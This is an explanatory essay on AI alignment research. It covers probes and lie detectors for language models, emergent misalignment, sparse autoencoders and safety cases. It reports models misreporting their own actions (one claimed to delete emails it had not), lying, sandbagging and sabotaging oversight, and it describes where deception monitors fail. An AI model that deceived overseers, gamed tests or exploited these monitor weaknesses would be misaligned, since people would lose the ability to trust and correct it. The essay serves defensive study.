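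A very capable system might use different concepts for different scales, even if it were trained on all of these together. One objection is that such training would force it to find a single set of concepts to cover them all, but the critics answer that physics itself hasn't found one. For example, treating light as rays works well for designing spectacles, but it predicts infinite brightness where the rays bunch together, as in the bright curves at the bottom of a cup. Treating light as waves removes the infinity, but physicists still use the pattern of rays to explain where the bright curves fall.

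Critics of the gas example also doubt that temperature corresponds to a single thing in nature, because it is the average energy of motion in a thin gas but something different in a box of light. This objection seems weak, because Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent in terms of which parts of a system share information, whatever the system is made of. A better objection is that physics doesn't dictate how to group microscopic states, so somebody has to choose. Almost any sensible choice gives the same temperature for a gas, but different choices may well give different summaries of a company or a society.

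The argument about training data is the strongest, because it predicts that networks trained without human data should share fewer of our concepts. Chess offers a partial test. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts could nevertheless be predicted from its internal activity. Some of its other knowledge was new to people but could be taught. In later work led by Lisa Schut, four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves and then did better on positions chosen to illustrate its ideas.

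The AlphaZero result is the best evidence here that recognisable concepts can persist in networks well above human ability, though chess is a favourable case. AlphaZero received the board already divided into pieces and squares, so it did not have to discover them, and it did not need to model people. The similarity scores for vision and language models come from networks trained on human records. The EEG networks learned from electrical signals instead, but those signals came from human brains, and the networks had no superhuman ability. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to a predictor of any strength, but only where its predictions match ours.

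The concepts most at risk may be those that a better theory would replace. One commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post compared a superintelligence's view of people to modern medicine's view of a nineteenth-century doctor who sorted illnesses by symptoms. Someone who understands the immune system in detail can still work out what the doctor meant by a fever, but would not use his categories to choose a treatment. Developers who gave a superintelligence a goal in their own terms would be relying on it to interpret those terms as they would have wished in cases their categories did not cover.

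## How well a network's knowledge and aims can be read from its internal activity

A concept inside a network helps developers only if they can find it and tell what the network does with it. The simplest tool for this is the linear probe. While the network processes an input, a researcher records the internal activity at one layer as a list of numbers, *h*, and computes

σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The list *w* has one weight for each number in *h*. The product *w* · *h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the constant *b* is added to that sum to give a total *z*. The S-shaped curve σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. For example, with three numbers instead of the usual thousands, *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (1, 0.5, −2) and *b* = 0.5 give a total of 1 and a score of 0.73. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of possible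 activity, and the score measures how far the activity lies in that direction.

The researcher labels some examples, say as true or false, and adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores match the labels. The network's own weights don't change. Only new examples are a fair test, because with 4,000 numbers per example, some choice of *w* and *b* will almost always fit 200 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

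A probe's high accuracy on new examples shows that the activity contains the information in a simple form. However, the network may not use that information, and the probe may have detected something that was merely correlated with the labelled property in the data. A researcher can get stronger evidence by adding a multiple of *w* to *h* while the network is running and observing the output. If pushing one way makes a behaviour more common and pushing the other way makes it rarer, the pattern affects the behaviour, whereas a correlation alone could arise because something else drives both. The researchers who subtracted Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of being tested used this method. A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a network, so a careful experiment also tries random directions with pushes of the same size.

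### Looking for what a network takes to be true

Labels run out when people can't tell which answers are right, as in the SmartVault. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without any. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question they wrote two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activity for both. They then subtracted the average activity for each ending, so that the probe couldn't just read the last word. Writing *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ for the probe's scores on the two versions, training minimised the average of

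[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to one. The second stops the probe from scoring everything at 0.5.

On average, these probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the networks' own answers and 83.7% for probes that did use labels. The team also tried to mislead the networks by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most networks, but one network's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that network rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The network's internal activity seems to have still encoded the right answers even when its output was wrong.

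However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that features other than truth also satisfy the formula. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", a probe makes both terms zero if it gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The team tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to chance (50%), and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, and the probes recovered her opinion instead of the reviewer's. These probes resemble the human simulator on a small scale. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods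 without labels to have the same trouble separating what a network knows from what a character in its text believes.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, went back to labeled data to test whether a probe trained where a model is truthful still works where it isn't. The team trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" did. When an addition prompt names Bob, for instance, the models accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. The team trained probes only on prompts naming Alice, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned to read either. They then tested the probes on prompts naming Bob.

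In the middle layers, probes mostly learned to read the correct answer. On a scale where 0% is a probe that reproduces Bob's mistakes and 100% is one that reads the correct answer from Alice's prompts, the best method scored 89%. It scored 75%, an AUROC of about 0.79, when the team trained it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. A separate method, trained without Bob's prompts, flagged his answers as abnormal with an AUROC of 0.95.

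In SmartVault terms, training usually produced something closer to the direct translator, which the worst-case argument gives no reason to expect. But the setting was favorable. Each model had to produce the right answers for Alice, so they were also available internally when Bob's name came up, and people could check all of them. A system that never has to give anyone the right answer might not store it in such an accessible form.

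### From false statements to deception

A network can say something false by mistake, so more recent probes look for statements that the model knows are false, or for an intention to deceive. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person and trained a probe to detect which instruction it had received. They gave the model only the start of each factual statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. With that corrected, the detection rate was 73.2%.

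The same recipe does much better on some lies than on others. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tested it on ten datasets in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). The AUROC was 0.984 in a game where the model had instructions to lie, but only 0.374 when social pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew. In the second case, the probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Probes of this type also tend to flag innocent fiction and role-play.

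Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 variants of the probe. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choices of layer and training facts accounted for less than 3% each. Across the ten datasets, the standard wording averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset in hindsight raised the average to 0.797. But probes trained directly on examples from a dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. This suggests that the information was nearly always present in the network's activity, but was hard to find without examples of the lie in question.

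That result is a problem because nobody has examples of the lies that matter most. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet evaluate a detector properly because they lack cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, found the same problem in the models that researchers use as test subjects. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe that the sky is green, or learned to give the reply automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of supposedly lying models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were meant to be hiding. One model, trained to believe secretly that its user was a woman, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time in new situations.

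They therefore built 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief while the answer denies it, and tested four detectors on them. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 50%. Apollo's probe scored 85% on models instructed to lie but only 52% on models trained to lie. A new probe, which reads the model's activity as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 81% to 65%, and a detector that uses the model's replies to unrelated questions fell from 85% to 50%. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 82%, but it had an advantage because the team had kept only lies that showed up in that reasoning.

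Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will let researchers conclude, for example, that there is a 95% chance a model doesn't believe it has some goal. They consider the strong hope far out of reach. Testing it is also circular, because researchers can prove that a test model is lying only if they can already detect the lie some other way. The tests therefore leave out lies that no existing method can detect.

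Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got the much better results described at the start. Seven of their eight hidden-goal models came from the same UK team, but their probes had far more varied training data and drew on six layers and many words at once. They also added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score when the model's reply was "Yes" with its score when it was "No", which cancels out the effect of the rest of the conversation. Performance was still improving when they ran out of data, at about 153,000 transcripts. These results suggest that at least some of the earlier failures came from weak probes rather than missing information.

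The team also tested agents secretly instructed to do something harmful alongside an ordinary task. The best probe's AUROC was 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did, and it cost much less to run.

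Two details weaken the hidden-goal results as evidence that a probe can read a model's aims. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe. The probe also did badly on one model, which had learned to underperform at mathematics. It scored 63% on that model, but 93% once the conversation included an example of the underperformance. The probe seems to detect what the model represents about itself at that moment, which may differ from what the model will do in another conversation. Reading the internals also isn't always the best way to uncover a secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), the most successful method was to write the beginning of a model's reply and let the model continue it.

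There is some evidence that different models share a representation of deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on small models from one family detected lies in two other families, and that a probe trained on English lies worked perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. These results seem at odds with the failures on lies told under pressure. Perhaps plain false statements have a common representation while other kinds of deception don't. A probe that generalizes across languages also won't necessarily generalize across motives for lying.

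### Why most alarms can be false

A high AUROC doesn't show how many alarms will be right, because that also depends on how common lies are. If *p* is the share of responses that are deceptive, *t* the share of those that the probe catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

P(deceptive | alarm) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 responses is deceptive, and that a probe flags 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. In a million responses, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones. Only about 1 in 106 of the 10,094 flagged responses would be deceptive.

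For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Showing that a probe's rate is that low would take more than 30,000 honest responses with no false alarms. An easier fix is to send every alarm to a second, more resource-intensive check. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 47% of the alarms it confirmed would be right. But the mistakes wouldn't be independent if both detectors mistook fiction for deception.

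Deception is sometimes much more common than this. *AgentDecept* (2026) put nine models through 477 tasks in simulated applications while applying pressure, such as a notice from a supposed authority or a corrupted file, and compared their final reports with what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro misreported in 24.8% of the cases that could be judged, GPT-6 Astra in 1.7% and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota, deleted no emails, and reported deleting all the ones it was supposed to. About 97% of the imaginary probe's alarms would be correct if the rate of deception were 24.8%, and about 63% would be correct if it were 1.7%.

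*AgentDecept* also tested a real probe for false reports. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn it caught only 7 of 37 misleading transcripts. If false alarms were independent, an honest transcript of 30 turns would have a 26% chance of setting off at least one. The experimenters replayed the transcripts through a different model from the ones that had done the deceiving and read that model's activity, so the probe had no access to anything the deceiving models knew that the transcripts didn't show.

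These are the detection rates that the studies report at fixed false-alarm rates:

| Probe and test | Lies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's 2025 probe, after the correction by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, model promoting a fictional seller, asked by a business customer | 94% | 2% |
| Same model, asked by a user on the free plan | 2% | 2% |
| *AgentDecept*, false reports | 18.9% | 1% of turns |
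| Same probe, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% of turns |
| Same probe, looser still | 100% | 5% of turns |

False alarms matter less when a developer is questioning one suspect model than when a monitor is screening millions of ordinary responses. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular hidden goal, and asks it about the goal once. With the rates in the second row, an alarm would raise that estimate to about 84%, and silence would lower it to under 1%. With the rates in the third row, neither result would change the estimate, because the probe is as likely to raise an alarm for an honest model as for a lying one. The developer has to know which row applies, and here that depends on a change of role that nobody may have thought to test.

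### Narrow training and a change of character

A probe looks for a property that someone chose in advance. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that developers may not know which properties to choose. They trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code, and the models began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code had no such effect, and neither did insecure code that the training data presented as educational. The effect apparently depended on what the answers implied about whoever was giving them.

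Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that emergent misalignment isn't limited to training on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

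Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made a reasoning model broadly misaligned. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was taking on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number, so it gives a model far less information than thousands of written examples do. Wang and colleagues took this result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

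To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder that split GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much more active each became after the bad training and kept the top 1,000. They then tested each one's causal effect by adding it to the original model's activity. Ten features controlled misbehaviour most strongly, and they called the strongest the toxic persona. Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and sometimes revealed a problem before ordinary tests did. Further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

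Later work supports the idea that the persona exists before the narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the pattern from a model before that training, then intervened on it, using random patterns for comparison. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar changes in several models, which gave misaligned answers between 16.67% and 35% of the time. In all of them, features linked to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, while those linked to refusal, empathy and being an assistant became weaker. However, most of the features with the largest changes had no evident connection with alignment, so anyone looking for the cause has to sort through many irrelevant changes.

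This is about the strongest case for relying on representations that models share, because people can recognise the concept, interventions confirm that it matters, and it appears repeatedly. But the same experiments also show that when one representation of a character serves many behaviours, a mistake in a narrow part of the training data can spread to all of them. Someone who knew only that the data were about cars wouldn't have predicted this.

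The toxic persona is also unlikely to expose the kind of system people worry about most. It represents a stock villain, presumably learned from human writing, and a model that acts like one by recommending bank robbery is easy to catch from its outputs alone. When OpenAI's team studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. A low reading on the villain feature would provide little reassurance about such a model unless someone had shown that its deception depends on the same pattern.

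### Incomplete lists of features

Researchers can find one feature that matters without a complete list of features, but they need a complete list to show that no other feature matters. The current lists are far from complete. Researchers measured a heavy loss of performance when they replaced part of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction, and this wasn't unusual. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. That estimate is for an autoencoder inserted at a single layer, and tracing a computation through the network requires autoencoders at several layers.

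Bushnaq thought many people missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. A rise in a language model's error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements are the hardest to obtain, but the two look the same on that scale. He added that a tool could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and still raise the error by only a fraction of a unit.

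In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread early evidence that networks are hard to interpret. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. For example, a well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks run out of neurons and combine unrelated concepts in the same ones. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in InceptionV1's design. In networks with better designs but the same size and training data, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He also thinks people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

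He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the outlook for inspecting networks is much better than the results with sparse autoencoders suggest. But understanding what most neurons respond to is not enough to know what a model will do, and the neurons nobody understands could be the ones that matter.

A separate problem is that detectors tend to become less reliable when developers train a model against them.

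### Translating activity into text

The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 consist of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, and a description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction less accurate. The method doesn't require a list of features or a property chosen in advance.

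This procedure doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they read as plausible accounts and became more informative as training went on. AI agents asked to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it, and those with it could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. The researchers checked their findings about Claude with independent methods, which seems essential because a fluent description can contain errors that are hard to notice.

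The main alternative to reading a network's internal activity is reading what the model writes as it reasons, but this is losing some of its value. In December 2026, Lindsey noted that OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. His team at Anthropic had spent years trying to break networks into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. Lindsey writes that tools for reading internal activity still need to be improved, evaluated and put to use.

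## How to choose and combine assumptions in a safety argument

Developers must decide what to rely on before anyone has finished evaluating such tools. Suppose a company can work on either of two safety methods. Method A has a 10% chance of success regardless of what networks are like. Method B has a 60% chance if networks share some regularity, such as a common way of representing deception, and no chance if they don't. The company thinks the regularity holds with probability *q*.

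### Three decision rules

To choose by expected value, you multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products for each option, and take the option with the highest total. You need a probability and a value for every possible result. If only success counts, A has an expected value of 0.1 and B has 0.6*q*, so B is better when *q* is above 1/6.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. It requires a list of the situations that count, but not their probabilities. If the regularity fails, method A still has a 10% chance of success and method B has none, so maximin always favors A. Even at *q* = 0.99, following it means giving up a 59% chance of success for a 10% one. The choice also depends on what you count as a result. Either method can fail, so if you compare final outcomes instead of chances of success, they tie under maximin.

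Another rule is to minimise the chance of catastrophe under several models of how AI will develop. This requires the models, an estimate for each option under each model, and a way to combine the estimates. Suppose that failure means catastrophe, and that three researchers put *q* at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. B's chance of success is 3%, 12% or 30%. The average is 15%, so a company that trusts all three researchers equally would choose B. A company that wants the best result under the most pessimistic model would choose A, but it would switch to B if that model were dropped. Deciding which models to take seriously therefore raises the same dispute as deciding how wide to make the class *C*.

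Minimising the chance of catastrophe ignores benefits, so it will usually favour building nothing if that is an option. Expected value counts benefits, but it needs a figure for how bad a catastrophe would be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the safety engineering definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. It notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, which makes even a negligible chance of it look infinitely bad. In response, it applies the British regulatory principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company may accept the remaining risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. That works for ordinary hazards, but no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite improvement, so applying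 the principle to existential catastrophe still requires treating the harm as finite or comparing only the probabilities of catastrophe.

The company might also test for the regularity before it chooses. At *q* = 0.5, a perfect test would let it use B when the regularity holds and A when it doesn't, raising the overall chance from 30% with B alone to 35%. A test that is right 80% of the time wouldn't help, because *q* would still be 0.2 after a negative result. That is above 1/6, so the company would still choose B. The test can change the decision only if it is right more than about 83% of the time.

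### Using both methods

If the company can afford both methods, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works at *q* = 0.5 is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. Adding A to B gains seven percentage points. The gain shrinks if the same things make both methods fail. In every row below, A still has a 10% chance overall and B has 30%:

| How the methods are related | Chance that at least one works |
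|---|---|
| They fail independently | 37% |
| When the regularity holds, A works only if B does | 35% |
| A turns out to need the regularity too, and works 20% of the time with it | 34% |
| A needs the regularity, and works only if B does | 30% |

The 35% could describe a company that sometimes skips its safety work to meet a deadline, which would defeat both methods at once. A still adds something in that case, because it can succeed in worlds where B cannot, but it adds nothing in the last row. A backup method is therefore worth having mainly for its different assumptions, and someone should check that they are different. A researcher who believes that a method assumes nothing about networks may have overlooked an assumption.

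The 37% figure also depends on the company funding both methods in full. If it instead has one budget to divide, and each method's chance of success grows with the square root of its share, the best split gives about 94% of the money to B. That split has a 30.8% chance of success, barely better than B alone. A larger field can do better, because different groups can each work on one method without anyone having to give up the favourite.

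### What a safety case records

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. A useful safety case for an AI system records the claim, the class of systems it covers, the evidence for each premise, what would refute that premise, and when someone must check it again.

Take a company that wants to use a coding model on its own research for three months. It claims that the chance of serious sabotage getting past its monitoring is at most 0.5%. It argues that there is at most a 2% chance that the model will attempt sabotage, and that a probe will catch at least 75% of attempts. Multiplying 2% by the 25% that the probe may miss gives 0.5%. The record might look like this, with invented figures:

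| Premise | Evidence | What would refute it | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model belongs to the class that the company tested: same weights, same tools | Training and access records | Further training, or a new tool | Before any change |
| It has at most a 2% chance of attempting sabotage | Alignment tests and the record of earlier models | A confirmed attempt, or signs that it behaves well only in tests | Monthly, and after any incident |
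| The probe catches at least 75% of attempts | It caught 170 of 200 staged attempts | A rate below 75% in any role the model fills | Before each new role |
| Nobody has trained the model against the probe | Training logs | A training run that used the probe's score | After every run |
| Staff act on an alarm before harm occurs | Drills | A drill in which they were too slow | Quarterly |

The 75% comes from working backwards from the claim. The argument still holds if the probe's detection rate falls from 85% to 80%, but it fails at 70%. The staged attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%, which is high enough if real attempts resemble them. But the probe in *Telling FIBS* caught most of one model's lies to business customers and almost none of its lies to users on the free plan. If the company's probe did as badly in a new role, the risk in that role would rise to almost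 2%, about four times the limit, so the company has to check again whenever the role changes, as well as at scheduled times.

A model trying to cause harm might well make more than one attempt. If the attempts were independent, a probe that misses 25% of them would miss five in a row only about 0.1% of the time. But in a role where the probe hardly works, it would probably miss all five, so the company can't rely much on catching one of several attempts until it has tested the probe in every role.

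Feakins and colleagues think that most safety cases for AI use the engineering term but omit much of the engineering method. One framework they criticise gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. More generally, they object that developers test a finished model, find nothing wrong and call it safe to deploy. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and passing tests is only part of the case for its safety. They want a safety case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Their worked example covers deceptive alignment and help with weapons, and lists controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards.

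This is a good reason to keep the row about training logs, since no test of the finished model would reveal that someone had trained it against the probe. The comparison with aircraft is a weaker reason for confidence, because engineers usually know why a design decision makes an engine safer, whereas the Anthropic team that reduced blackmail by training on ethical advice didn't fully understand why it worked. A record of careful training decisions supports a safety argument only to the extent that there is evidence those decisions have the intended effect.

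Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases encourage bad reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. They share his worry about bad safety cases, which safety engineers call "paper safety" because they only confirm a decision somebody has already made. Writing down what would refute each premise gives some protection against this, because an outsider can then check whether any of those things has happened.

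### How Google DeepMind states its assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to reduce severe risks from very capable AI. It names five assumptions:

1. Developers will go on building the most advanced systems in the current way, with more computing power and data, learning and search, and better algorithms.
2. Progress won't stop when AI matches the most capable people.
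3. Nobody knows how soon highly capable AI will arrive.
4. AI that does research could make progress accelerate.
5. Abilities will grow fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort grow.

Google DeepMind also describes what would refute the first assumption. If the current approach stopped producing better systems, much of the planned safety work would lose its relevance, but most of the danger would also go away. If a new kind of AI replaced the current approach, the company would have to fundamentally reconsider its plans. The evidence for the assumption extends about five years ahead, to 2030.

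The fifth assumption, which the company calls approximate continuity, narrows the class of systems the most. Because of it, the company says its approach doesn't have to withstand arbitrarily capable AI. The company can prepare for abilities it can already foresee and leave others until there is more evidence about them. It postpones risks such as systems that edit their own weights and systems that rethink their goals while reasoning. Citing the report on eliciting latent knowledge, it accepts that overseeing a system with superhuman concepts raises serious theoretical problems in the worst case. It still expects overseers to manage a moderately stronger system, even if the same methods would fail with superintelligence.

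The company cites several kinds of evidence for continuity. Large jumps have been rare in other technologies. In one study of language models, forecasts of scores on broad tests for systems trained with ten times as much computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points. Another study predicted average scores to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power. The company considers occasional surprises tolerable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

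This evidence is all about abilities, but a safety case also needs findings about behaviour to hold for future models. Even if abilities improve smoothly, with no jump in any score, a model can start to recognise when it is being tested.

Continuity in this sense also doesn't mean that abilities grow smoothly over time. If AI systems take over much of the research, effort could grow very fast, and abilities with it. If a company rechecks its premises every three months, inputs that quadruple each year would grow by about 41% between checks, while inputs that grow a hundredfold each year would more than triple. Tying the next check to growth in the inputs would be safer than tying it to a date. Google DeepMind's answer to acceleration is to use AI to speed up safety research too, which adds the assumption that people can trust the AI doing that research.

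The same document distinguishes four kinds of argument that a model is not badly misaligned. The developer may argue that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind considered this argument appropriate for the models of 2025 but thought it might soon stop working. The sabotage example above relies on supervision, the claim that people would notice harmful behaviour and stop it. An argument from incentives is based on the training process, and is hard to extend to every situation the model might meet. An argument from understanding would certify the finished model without checking every input. It would come closest to a worst-case guarantee, and the company says the field is far from having one.

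Google DeepMind proposes testing such premises with alignment stress tests, in which a team tries to show that an assumption in the plan is false. If the team succeeds, its example can help other researchers study and prevent the failure.

### How Anthropic's premises changed

Anthropic's reports show what happens to stated premises as models improve. Its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Anthropic didn't consider these points sufficient on their own, and also analysed the most likely routes to sabotage one by one. The report stated that it also covered the later Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people, and says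 that dealing with a real deployment exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

By February 2026, Anthropic was making a broader claim in its report on Opus 4.6. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes Anthropic as saying that any model trained under the company's current practices in the near future is "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals". This is an empirical claim about what a particular training method produces, and it covers models that didn't yet exist. Because "relatively unlikely" and "near future" are vague, it's unclear what would refute the claim or when it expires.

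Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* also argues that Opus 4.6 can't undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks. That premise weakens as the model improves. Anthropic wrote the same month that it was already increasingly difficult to rule out that the model had reached the threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

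In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using the model more widely inside the company. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use by staff. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on staged deployment and repeated authorisation. This supports rechecking each premise of a safety argument after deployment, when the evidence comes from conditions most like those the argument is about.

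In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The August report lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or running copies of itself unnoticed. It divides the expected harm into terms for different kinds of misalignment. Each term is a product of probabilities, and the report argues that enough of these probabilities are low.

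Much of that argument depends on the single premise that the models can't do much to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Suppose that four lines of evidence would each miss a serious problem 20% of the time. If they failed independently, all four would miss it only 0.16% of the time. But if there were a 5% chance that the model could hide the problem from all four, the chance that all four missed it would be at least 5%, about thirty times higher. Adding a fifth line that also depended on the model being bad at hiding would barely reduce that chance.

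For dangers outside the eight routes, the August report relies largely on a hard search that found none. This is close to Christiano's standard of having no plausible failure story left. But Christiano keeps inviting people to attack the method, whereas a company that wants to use its model has a reason to stop looking.

### Evidence in proportion to harm

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a premise should need stricter evidence when its being false could lead to a more severe or less reversible failure. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie uses this as an analogy rather than a target, because AI has neither the long accident record nor the list of known failure modes that would make such a number meaningful.

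The principle follows from holding the acceptable expected harm fixed. If a failure would do 1,000 times as much damage, its probability has to be 1,000 times lower, and showing that by testing alone takes about 1,000 times as many trials without a failure. At some severity, the developer can't run enough trials and needs an argument about how the system works or a way to limit the damage.

Navaie proposes the lightest requirements for exploratory work, which would only have to label its conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a list of uncertainties. Claims used to justify deploying a system would have to meet all eight of his principles, including an independent attempt to break the result. They would also have to include a register of assumptions and possible failures, and state the conditions under which people should reconsider.

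To see how far current research is from this, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, nine discussed their limitations, and none cited independent verification of its main claim. He calls this a pilot because the sample is small and he did all the scoring himself. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 69% for the share of papers reporting worst-case or adversarial results, and 0% to 28% for the share citing independent verification.

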